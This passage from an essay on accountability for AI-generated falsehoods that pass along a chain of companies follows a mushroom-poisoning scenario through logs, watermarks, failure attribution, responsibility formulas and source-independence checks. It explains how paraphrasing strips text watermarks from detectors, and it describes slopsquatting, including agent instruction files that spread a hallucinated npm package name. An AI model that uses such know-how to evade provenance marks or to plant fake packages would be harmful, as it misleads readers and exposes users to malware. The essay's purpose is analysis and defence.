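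B's invoices could outlast everything else, since tax law makes companies keep their accounts for years. They would show that B paid A, but not which articles A's model wrote.

Anyone can look at a live page or a public archive. Under EU data protection law, the reader can ask D for their own chat history, and the botanist can ask D for the personal data it holds about them. They would need to go to court for most other records. Courts can order the companies being sued to disclose documents, and English and American courts can sometimes order disclosure from a company outside the lawsuit. A court can't bring back a deleted log, but it may presume the missing fact against a company that should have kept the log.

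### Matching and dating the pages

If B's records are gone, the pages are the best evidence. Software can find near-copies by cutting each text into overlapping runs of words and measuring what fraction of the runs appear in both texts. "The cap is safe to eat after brief cooking" contains seven runs of three words. If a copier changes "brief" to "short", five of the seven survive. The two sentences then have nine different runs between them and share five, or 56%. A rewriting tool might produce "You can eat the cap once you have cooked it for a little while", which shares no runs with the original. Programs that compare meanings could match those two sentences, but they would also match articles whose authors independently wrote the same thing.

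Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared facts. Many articles about mushrooms agree on when they grow, but two that report the same nonexistent fraud conviction almost certainly have a common source. That source could be B's page or, if five farms had each used A's model, the model itself. In the second case, B's degree of responsibility would fall from 1 to 1/4. To tell which it was, an investigator would have to look for details that a model is unlikely to produce twice, such as an odd order of paragraphs or a broken caption introduced by B's website.

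Dates may not show which page came first, because a site's owner can put any date on a page, and a visit by C's crawler proves only that the page existed by then. If the crawler found one of the copies on Monday and B's article on Thursday, the crawl dates would wrongly suggest that B was the copier. Web archives have the same limitation and save only some pages.

### Marks inside the text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer hides in a model's output. In one common method, the software uses each token (a word or part of a word) to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token next. A detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A detector with a threshold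 of four standard deviations above the average would flag a text of that length if it had at least 129 green tokens.

Copying a text word for word preserves its watermark, but paraphrasing replaces the tokens that carry it. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three watermarking methods on 30 marked texts each. The detectors missed 70%, 80% and 83% of the unaltered texts. A small language model then paraphrased the texts that the detectors had recognized, which removed every mark for two of the methods and 98.3% for the third. The third method, an open-source version of Google's SynthID, also flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human texts as machine-written.

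The high miss rates before paraphrasing probably reflect this setup. Tamim and Khan cite a larger test, by Liang and colleagues, in which SynthID's detector recognized 99.8% of unaltered texts. The results after paraphrasing are also less precise than they look, since all the paraphrases that counted for one method came from nine texts. But detection rates also fell in the larger test, to 49.8% for SynthID after moderate paraphrasing and to below 30% for every method after one pass through ChatGPT. *VOW* (2026) reports that no method it tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing, including paraphrasing by the newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

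The four copies would therefore probably carry no readable mark from A's model, but B's page might have one, because B published the article without reading or editing it. Even then, the mark would identify a model and not a customer. Tamim and Khan add that the mark could come from another model trained on A's output, or from someone who forged it. A would also have to keep a working detector for its older models, or an update could make earlier marks unreadable.

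The EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output. For systems on the market before August 2, 2026, the duty began only on December 2, so an article that B published before then may have no mark. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a code of practice on these duties requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), so D's answer about the mushroom might be too short to need one. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories.

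The signatories must provide detectors, in principle free of charge, and make them work together by February 2, 2027, so that an investigator doesn't have to try each company's detector in turn. Logging outputs remains optional, although the law firm PLMJ notes that the code describes logs as better suited to text than digital fingerprints are. Leaving logs optional seems a missed opportunity, because A could compare a paraphrased page with its stored articles even after the watermark was gone.

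The Act also requires publishers to label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A publisher that follows the code has to document how it organizes its reviews, but not each review. If B claimed that an employee had read the mushroom article, there might be no record to prove otherwise.

### Credentials, detectors and training data

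C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed record to a file, showing who or what made the file and how it has changed. The signature reveals tampering. But anyone can copy the words without the record, and the EU code acknowledges that free-form text can't carry such metadata. A record might help if B's article included a machine-made photograph of the mushroom, but a site that copied the photograph could strip the record, a problem that the IPTC, a news industry standards body, describes for images.

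Detectors of machine-written text work without a mark, because they rely on patterns that distinguish models' writing from people's. The one Allaham and Diakopoulos used missed about three in ten articles from known AI-written sites, and a detector trained on older models may do worse on new ones. In the mushroom case, a detector might flag all five pages, since a rewriting tool replaces one machine's prose with another's. But the detector would not reveal which model wrote the first article.

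If investigators did identify A's model, they could try to trace the claim by searching the model's training text for the botanist's name, or by using statistical methods that estimate how much each training document affected an output. The direct test would be to train the model again without a suspect document, which is far too expensive for a large model. Investigators would also need the training data for the version that B used, because an updated model may have learned from different text. And, as Kalai and colleagues showed, the claim may have no source in the training text. Finding no article about a conviction would support the view that A's model made it up, although a search for exact words could miss a paraphrase of the accusation.

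### Running the engine again

The UK Legal Statement expects experts to rerun AI systems with different inputs, which here means different sets of pages. With D's fixed rule, one run for each combination of pages would be enough. Real answer engines can give different answers to the same question, so each combination needs many runs. Suppose an engine calls the mushroom edible in 90 of 100 runs with all five pages, in 89 with one copy removed, and in 4 with only B's page left. Chance could easily explain the drop from 90 to 89, but not the drop to 4.

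The rerun has to match the original conditions, but a mismatch can go unnoticed. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 points in simulated tasks where tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each point five times. The five restored runs always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

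This test shows that reruns can agree with each other and still be wrong about the past, but it used no language model, so it doesn't show how often reruns of real agents go wrong. Before removing anything, D should repeat the original question and compare the result with its log. If D has since updated its model, or saved only the pages' addresses, the experiment would test a different engine.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that changes a chosen step in an agent's run, reruns the rest many times, and measures how often the outcome changes. The method correctly identified the important steps in artificial examples with known answers, but it has not yet been shown to work on real failures.

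### Finding the faulty step when every log exists

When one company runs a whole team of agents, it can keep a complete log, and the remaining problem is reading it correctly. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such teams. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure by looking for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours on the task and was unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgments.

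The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. A model that went through the log one step at a time was better at finding the exact step, but did so in only 14.2% of cases. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, both methods almost never found the exact step.

Newer models do much better, especially on short logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Zhang and colleagues' set of failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model first map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace the error along those connections. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate test whose logs also include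 everything each agent received.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Deng and colleagues, short and long logs together | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The results for long logs seem to come from only 28 failures, so small differences between models mean little. Deng and colleagues also found the right step in 80.3% of cases on another test, but the researchers had planted a single error in each run. Simply giving a model the whole log worked about 70% of the time on that test, which suggests that planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

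A model can name the right agent without finding the step where the error occurred. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an older model named the right agent in 59.8% of the long logs but the right step in only 6.9%, and it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

A model's internal activity may also contain information about an error that doesn't appear in its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For one of these models, the classifier picked out the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time.

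These percentages measure agreement with experts, who were given different instructions in the two tests. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if the team had given it the job of catching such errors and it failed. If one company ran the whole mushroom chain as a team of agents, the correct answer would be the writing agent in the first test and whichever agent had the job of checking in the second. A model could therefore score well on one test and badly on the other while describing the same events accurately.

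Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to judging finished logs at all, because a reader can't distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. This is a fair objection to treating the answers as proof, but they are still useful for choosing which steps to test in a rerun. When Chen and colleagues let a program check its initial answers by rerunning the system, its accuracy at identifying the exact step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

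### When nobody holds all the logs

Nobody could give a model the complete log of the mushroom case, because the companies never shared one. Chen and colleagues found that when a log lacked the agents' inputs and the descriptions of the system, accuracy in identifying the exact step where the error occurred fell from 30% to 17%. An investigator hired by D would be missing the logs of entire companies.

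*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a smaller version of the problem, in which one agent gives a task to another, the second agent calls an outside service, and the log records that call but not who started the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where agents from different organizations interact and nobody can link their records. It proposes that each organization sign its own part of the log and that they all use a shared identity system. A hospital and its suppliers could write this into their contracts, but the owners of anonymous copying sites have no reason to take part.

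*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traces of each agent's work into the text as the agents write it. A company could require this of its own team, but D can't require it of a content farm.

The mushroom chain has one advantage over a team of agents, because its intermediate results were public and the false conviction is distinctive enough to search for. An outsider could probably find the five pages without any company's help, and might show that four were copies. But the outsider would need a surviving watermark or records from A or B to connect B's page to A's model.

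### Can responsibility be calculated?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want companies to keep records detailed enough for investigators to calculate each party's responsibility. They begin with causal contribution:

κ(p) = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without p's decisions)

Here p is a party, and Pr is the probability of the harm. Because D follows a fixed rule, every probability in the mushroom case is 1 or 0, so κ gives the same result as the but-for test. It is 1 for A, B, C and D, and 0 for the owner of each copying site. If one person owned all four sites, that person's κ would be 1, even though the pages and their effect would be the same.

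Each party's share of responsibility, ρ, must be proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is otherwise 0. The parties' shares add up to 1 when combined with a remainder for institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap and did not. If A, B and D could have foreseen the harm and C could not, then A, B and D must have equal shares.

Finally, Hu and colleagues arrange responsibility in a tensor, which is a table with more than two directions. This one has three: the party, the harm and the dimension of responsibility. Their eight dimensions are law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. A party's share for one harm is a weighted sum over the dimensions:

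ρ(p) = w₁R₁(p) + w₂R₂(p) + … + w₈R₈(p)

R is the party's entry on a dimension, w is that dimension's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The table below covers only two dimensions and uses invented entries for the poisoning.

| Party | Law | Practice | Share with equal weights | Share if law counts for 80% | Share if practice counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
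| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Institutions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On the same facts, B is the most responsible party if law is given more weight, and D is if practice is. None of these results satisfies the earlier rule either, because A, B and D have the same κ and should have equal shares. The weights can therefore change the companies' shares only by breaking the proportionality that was supposed to tie responsibility to cause.

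Hu and colleagues accept that people will dispute the weights, but they argue that the framework makes these choices visible and open to debate. They also want each deployment to set its weights in advance. This is a good argument for a hospital and its suppliers, who could agree on weights before anything goes wrong. In the mushroom case, however, the companies would be choosing weights after the poisoning, when each knew which ones favored it. Hu and colleagues' own example doesn't test this, because it divides the blame for a web-browsing agent's failure among a skill developer, a platform operator and others without giving numerical shares.

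The paper also reports an experiment in which monitoring programs predicted from unfinished logs that an agent was about to fail. The monitors learned only which patterns tend to come before failures, and those patterns may not cause them, so the result does not establish the paper's claim that causal contribution (κ) can be estimated while an agent is running. To estimate κ, someone would have to rerun the task without one party's decisions.

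Shah's method uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide responsibility without weights. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and each contributor's share is the fraction of orders in which it completes the conditions for the harm. If we include only the five pages, and a copy has no effect without B's original, B's page gets 4/5 and each copy 1/20. If we also include A's model, C's index and D's engine, each copy's share falls to 1/280, and B's page and the three systems get about a quarter each. If the reader's 100,000 euros were divided this way, the owner of a copying site would pay 5,000 euros in the first case and about 357 in the second, only because the investigator listed three more contributors.

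## Where in the chain should the failure be fixed?

However the 100,000 euros are divided, someone has to change a link in the chain to prevent the next poisoning. The company that deserves the most blame may be in a poor position to do it.

In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, the injury researchers Baker and Haddon (1974) argued that planners should choose the measures that prevent the most harm, regardless of the relative importance of the causes. A drunk driver may be entirely to blame for a crash, but a guardrail can still save the people in the car, and it works just as well if the cause was a burst tire or an icy road.

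A party can also lose the power to fix a failure over time while remaining just as much to blame for it. Content farm B could have prevented the poisoning by not publishing its article. Once the four copies are online, B can no longer stop the harm by itself, because D's engine will still find four pages that agree even if B deletes its article.

### Five possible repairs

| Repair | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost | Who has a reason to do it |
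|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes its model more accurate | Many false claims before anyone publishes them | Errors by people and by other models | Training and testing | A, if its better customers demand it |
| B has a person review each article | Errors that the reviewer recognizes | Plausible errors, and everything on other farms | The reviewer's time | Hardly anyone at B |
| C removes false pages from its index | The claim, for every engine that uses C's index | Copies nobody has reported, and other indexes | Investigating complaints | C, mainly under legal pressure |
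| D checks where its sources got their claims | Copied claims from any farm or model | Errors that separate sources share | Slower answers and more refusals | D, which may have to compensate readers |
| D warns readers | Harm to readers who act on the warning | Harm to everyone else, including the botanist | Very little | D, which may hope to shift the blame |

A more accurate writing model would help all of A's customers, but farms can use other models. If A supplies half of all farms and halves its error rate, the number of false articles falls by only a quarter, assuming all the models were equally inaccurate before.

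Human review fails because it can cost more than an article earns. Suppose B earns 2 euros in advertising from each article and a competent reviewer charges 10 to check one. B would lose money on every article it reviewed, so it would either ignore a duty to review or close. Closing would also protect readers, at least until the owner opened another site under a new name. Google now tells websites to "manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publication, as Schwartz reported in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (2026), but publishers that already employ editors are the most likely to follow this advice.

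Company C can act against every farm at once, but it first has to learn which pages are false, and it would have to remove at least four of the five to change D's answer. Google's new spam rule for AI answers targets deliberate manipulation, not mistakes like B's. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why the rule is difficult to enforce at the source.

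D's engine is the last place where a company can stop the claim, whichever model or farm it came from. A check there would also protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. Baker and Haddon call this passive protection and prefer it where feasible. Purifying the public water supply is passive, whereas telling people to boil their water is active. D is also the company most likely to pay the reader, and it may be the cheapest preventer in the sense used in liability law.

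Source checks cost money. Ray watched ChatGPT's paid model answer a question about a Google update in spring 2026. It went through six rounds of reasoning and limited some searches to the sites of recognized experts. The free model, which most people use, did less. A fixed rule never to call a wild mushroom safe to eat would be cheaper for D. It would have saved this reader but would not have helped the botanist or someone asking about a medicine.

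Warnings rely on readers to protect themselves, and the evidence from road safety is discouraging. Baker and Haddon describe an experiment in which viewers on one of a community's two television cables repeatedly saw professionally made messages about seat belts, which did not increase belt use. Even in cars that would not start until people in the front seats had operated their belts, use rose only from about a quarter of drivers to about half. D would have to check the sources before it could write a more useful warning, such as "all five pages appear to repeat one article".

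### Why a correction at the origin does not spread

Suppose B learns of the error and replaces its article with a correction. C's index keeps the old article until the crawler's next visit, so B's page still counts as support for the false claim until it is crawled again. After that, D's engine still finds the copies on the four other sites, which took the text once and have no reason to check B's page again.

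The claim may also persist after all five pages are deleted, because developers collect web text to train new models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how false machine-written content can enter search results and training sets, then reappear in new output. If a developer collected the pages in April, deleting them in June would not remove them from the training data. A model trained on that data might generate the claim that the mushroom is edible without retrieving any page.

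Ray's experience shows that a public correction may achieve little. AI products were still describing the invented "Perspectives" update months after she posted about the error, even though Perplexity's chief executive had flagged her post to the company's head of search. When Ray questioned a model further, its replies seemed to reflect that the update had never happened, so the correct information may have been available to the model without affecting its first answer.

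A correction therefore has to reach the places that still use the claim. Publishing it where the claim began mainly helps B's visitors.

### Counting sources instead of pages

D's two-page rule gives no protection against copies, so D needs a test of source independence, which estimates how many separate sources stand behind the pages. It could work like this:

1. Find the pages that assert the claim, leaving out those that deny it.
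2. Compare every pair for signs of a common origin, such as the same unusual details, the same order of points, a shared owner or a credit to the same article.
3. Put related pages into one family, and count each family once.
4. Look for what each family relies on, such as a court record or a mycologist's field guide.

The five mushroom pages are worded differently, but all five call the same poisonous mushroom edible and report the same nonexistent conviction, a combination that appears nowhere else. All ten pairs of pages are therefore related, so the pages form one family and D's engine would not repeat either claim. D's task is easier than tracing the error for a court because D doesn't need to know which page came first.

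Often the evidence for a common origin will be uncertain. Statisticians have a formula for similar cases, in which measurements partly share their errors:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of pages, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for completely separate pages to 1 for perfect copies. Five pages count as five sources at r = 0, about 1.5 at r = 0.6, and one at r = 1. At r = 0.6, even a thousand pages count as fewer than 1.7 sources, so if D required two effective sources, no number of such pages would be enough. The formula is only a rough guide, because D would have to estimate r, and web pages are not measurements of equal quality.

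The test is harder to apply if five farms independently ask A's model for an article. The pages won't credit a common article and may order their points differently, so only the shared false details connect them. But true stories share unusual details too. If the botanist really had been convicted, five newspapers might all have reported it from one court record, and a strict test would put them in a single family and suppress a true report.

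The last step matters because one family that relies on a court record deserves more trust than five that rely on nothing. An engine with this rule would still reject some true claims from small sites that have no supporting documents. That seems acceptable for claims about poisons and crimes, but probably not for a shop's opening hours. The test would also miss someone who took the time to write five different articles and invent a separate source for each.

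C is better placed than D to do the grouping. It already has the text of every page and the date its crawler first found each one, and it could group the pages once and share the result with every engine that uses its index. D would still have to decide how many families an answer needs.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers face a similar problem with packages, which are ready-made code they download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist. An attacker can then register that name and upload malicious code, which the next person who follows the model's advice will install. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

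Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist, using 16 models and 576,000 samples of code. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes preventing such inventions while the model is writing, 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

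*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates were between 3.6% and 5.0%, and the one open model did about as well as the others. The best commercial model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%, so the gap had closed but the lowest rate had not fallen. All five models also invented the same 104 names. If one developer taught its model to avoid those names, an attacker who had registered them could still reach users of the other four.

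The registries can do more, because a blocked name is harmless whichever model invents it. Churilov found at least 23 names that the models still suggested after the registries had removed malicious packages with those names. People who followed the suggestions could no longer download that malware. But PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the names he had reported open to registration.

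Attackers seem to have used few of these opportunities so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep the names from attackers.

Churilov's own work also shows how slowly corrections spread. Earlier versions of the paper gave the number of shared names as 127, partly because they counted some correct code as errors. Anyone who quoted that number has to notice the new version and correct the quoted figure by hand. The list of names had also become public by accident, and someone else's copy remained online after Churilov withdrew the list in November.

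A case from January 2026 resembles the mushroom chain more closely. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen found 237 software projects on GitHub that contained instructions for AI agents to install "react-codeshift", a package that had never existed. The name seems to combine two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced every mention to a single upload of 47 machine-written instruction files for agents in October 2025. About a hundred projects were direct copies, one user had put the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. The 237 projects could therefore look like independent endorsements of the package, though they all came from one source.

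Eriksen registered the name and left the package empty. This one step protected anyone using the 237 projects but didn't correct the projects themselves. The package then got one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

The evidence for this case is Eriksen's account, and his employer, Aikido, sells security software. The trail of copies should be reliable, since GitHub records who copied what. Eriksen's claim that a model invented the name is less certain, because he infers it from the name itself and the machine-written files around it. Some of the downloads may have come from curious people.

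Since Eriksen registered react-codeshift, a program that checks only whether a package exists would approve it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found this weakness to be common. They tested models that run on a programmer's own computer, and half of the suspicious names they flagged already belonged to registered packages, mostly poor imitations of well-known ones. They therefore added a second check of each package's name and registry record. D's engine needs the same kind of second check, because a page that agrees with a claim is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

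### What works when one company runs everything

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analyzed 150 incidents in systems that combined at least two AI components, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. The failures arose throughout these systems, with 25% in retrieval, 21% in text generation, 19% in outside tools, 19% in the software that coordinates the parts, and 16% in the exchange of data between parts.

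In about a third of the incidents, the failure grew as it passed from one component to the next. In half of them, the system kept producing wrong output while passing every automatic health check. Operators took 4.2 days on average to notice such a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. At one company, a routine update left the search index incompatible with the software that handled users' questions. The index returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

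Paul and Nandy then built a six-component system and deliberately introduced 23 kinds of fault. Circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated errors, reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures and added about an eighth of a second to each request. Strict rules for data formats prevented 92% of the failures in data exchange. These results come from one test system, so they don't show how well the same safeguards would have worked in the 150 incidents.

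D could use such safeguards inside its own engine, but they would not have saved the reader. The quality checks tested whether the retrieved documents were relevant to the question and whether the answer agreed with them. The five mushroom pages were relevant, and D's answer agreed with all of them.

The circuit breaker is a better model for a chain of systems run by unrelated operators, because D could stop using a site after several of its claims had proved false, without the site's cooperation. But D would need some way to learn that the claims were false, and a mistaken block could deprive an honest publisher of many readers. The long delays in discovering silent failures would probably be even longer between companies, since no one measures whether the whole chain still produces true answers.

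### What organizations do after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues collected one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three incident databases and used a language model to find the reported responses. They classified 6,893 entries, about a third of which mentioned an investigation into the causes. Depending on the database, 34% to 45% involved courts, police or regulators, and 20% to 25% involved someone restricting or withdrawing an AI system. Only 3% to 4% recorded a denial or a refusal to act.

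The figures describe what newspapers report. Journalists are more likely to hear of a lawsuit than of a quiet repair, and a company that ignores a complaint may never appear in the news. The study also didn't check whether companies did what they announced or whether it worked. Its 32 types of response include reporting an incident, but none specifically covers sending a correction to other companies that had used the faulty output.

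Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses by what they do for the people affected. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening again. In the mushroom case, each would come from a different group of people:

| Response | For the reader | For the botanist | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The engine stops calling the mushroom edible | The engine stops reporting a conviction | D |
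| Repair | Medical treatment, as far as it can help | Former clients learn that the story was false | Doctors for the reader, and D and the websites for the botanist |
| Reparation | 100,000 euros | Payment for lost work | Whichever companies are liable and solvent |
| Prevention | A source check before the next answer | The same check | Mainly C and D |

A response also has to be possible, and the parties needed to carry it out have to agree or be compelled. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital. A supplier updates its transcription software, which then gets some medical terms wrong when doctors with certain accents dictate them. Another company's program uses the transcripts to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and its predictions get worse. The hospital can replace the sepsis program, but this may not help if the new one relies on the same transcripts.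 The company that made the sepsis program may not know that the transcription supplier exists.

The company that runs the hospital's electronic records deals with all of them, so it could notice that the trouble began with the update. In the mushroom chain, C's index is closest to this position, but C has no contract with the farms and may see no reason to look.

### Duties between strangers

Contracts can require a hospital's suppliers to warn each other. Parties with no contract between them would need a general duty to warn, which could take the form of a correction notice passed down the chain. Software has a partial precedent in OSV, a public database that lists known malicious packages and can be consulted by other programs. In a similar system for the web, the botanist could submit the false sentence, the addresses of the five pages and an official certificate showing no convictions.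 Every engine that used those pages would then have to recheck the claim before repeating it.

Sending the notice from site to site would work badly. B has no record of which sites copied its article, and those sites may be anonymous. Suppose B corrects its own page and each of the four copying sites has a 50% chance of acting on the notice. D's answer changes only if at most one false copy remains, which has about a 31% chance of happening. Even if each site has a 90% chance of acting, the false answer remains about one time in twenty. A notice sent directly to C and D doesn't depend on the sites.

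Existing procedures don't quite fit this purpose. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explains what website owners can do if an AI answer misattributes their content, but the botanist owns none of the five pages.

The most serious objection to correction notices is abuse. Someone who really was convicted of a crime could send forged documents to every engine and make true reports disappear. A notice should therefore trigger a new check instead of automatic removal, and the owners of the pages should be able to reply. A public list of false accusations could also spread them, so it would have to identify pages without repeating what they said about anyone.

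Companies C and D would also gain more power to decide what counts as true. Lawmakers could limit the duty to physical dangers and to facts that an official document can settle, such as a conviction. The duty would then not cover most false statements on the web, which is a real loss, but a search company would not have to rule on political or scientific disputes.

A standing investigation body, similar to the NTSB, could deal with the gap that the STAMP analysis found, where nobody oversees the whole chain. It would need the power to obtain records from companies that have no contract with each other, and to publish its findings for all of them. It could not investigate every wrong answer, so it might take only cases of death or serious injury and claims that several engines had repeated. Companies would object that their logs contain trade secrets and private conversations. The body would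 have little power over a farm abroad, and it would often arrive after A had deleted its records, unless the law required A to keep them longer.

Such a body would first have to hear about the poisonings. Baker and Haddon describe a simple method from the 1970s. Every evening, a nationally representative sample of 119 American emergency rooms listed the day's product-related injuries. A central agency collected the lists overnight, and officials used the results to set safety standards. Emergency rooms could now ask poisoned patients what advice they had followed. If patients in three cities named three different answer engines but described the same mushroom, investigators would have reason to look for a common source before any of the companies noticed a problem. The survey would miss the botanist, whose injury doesn't bring anyone to a hospital.
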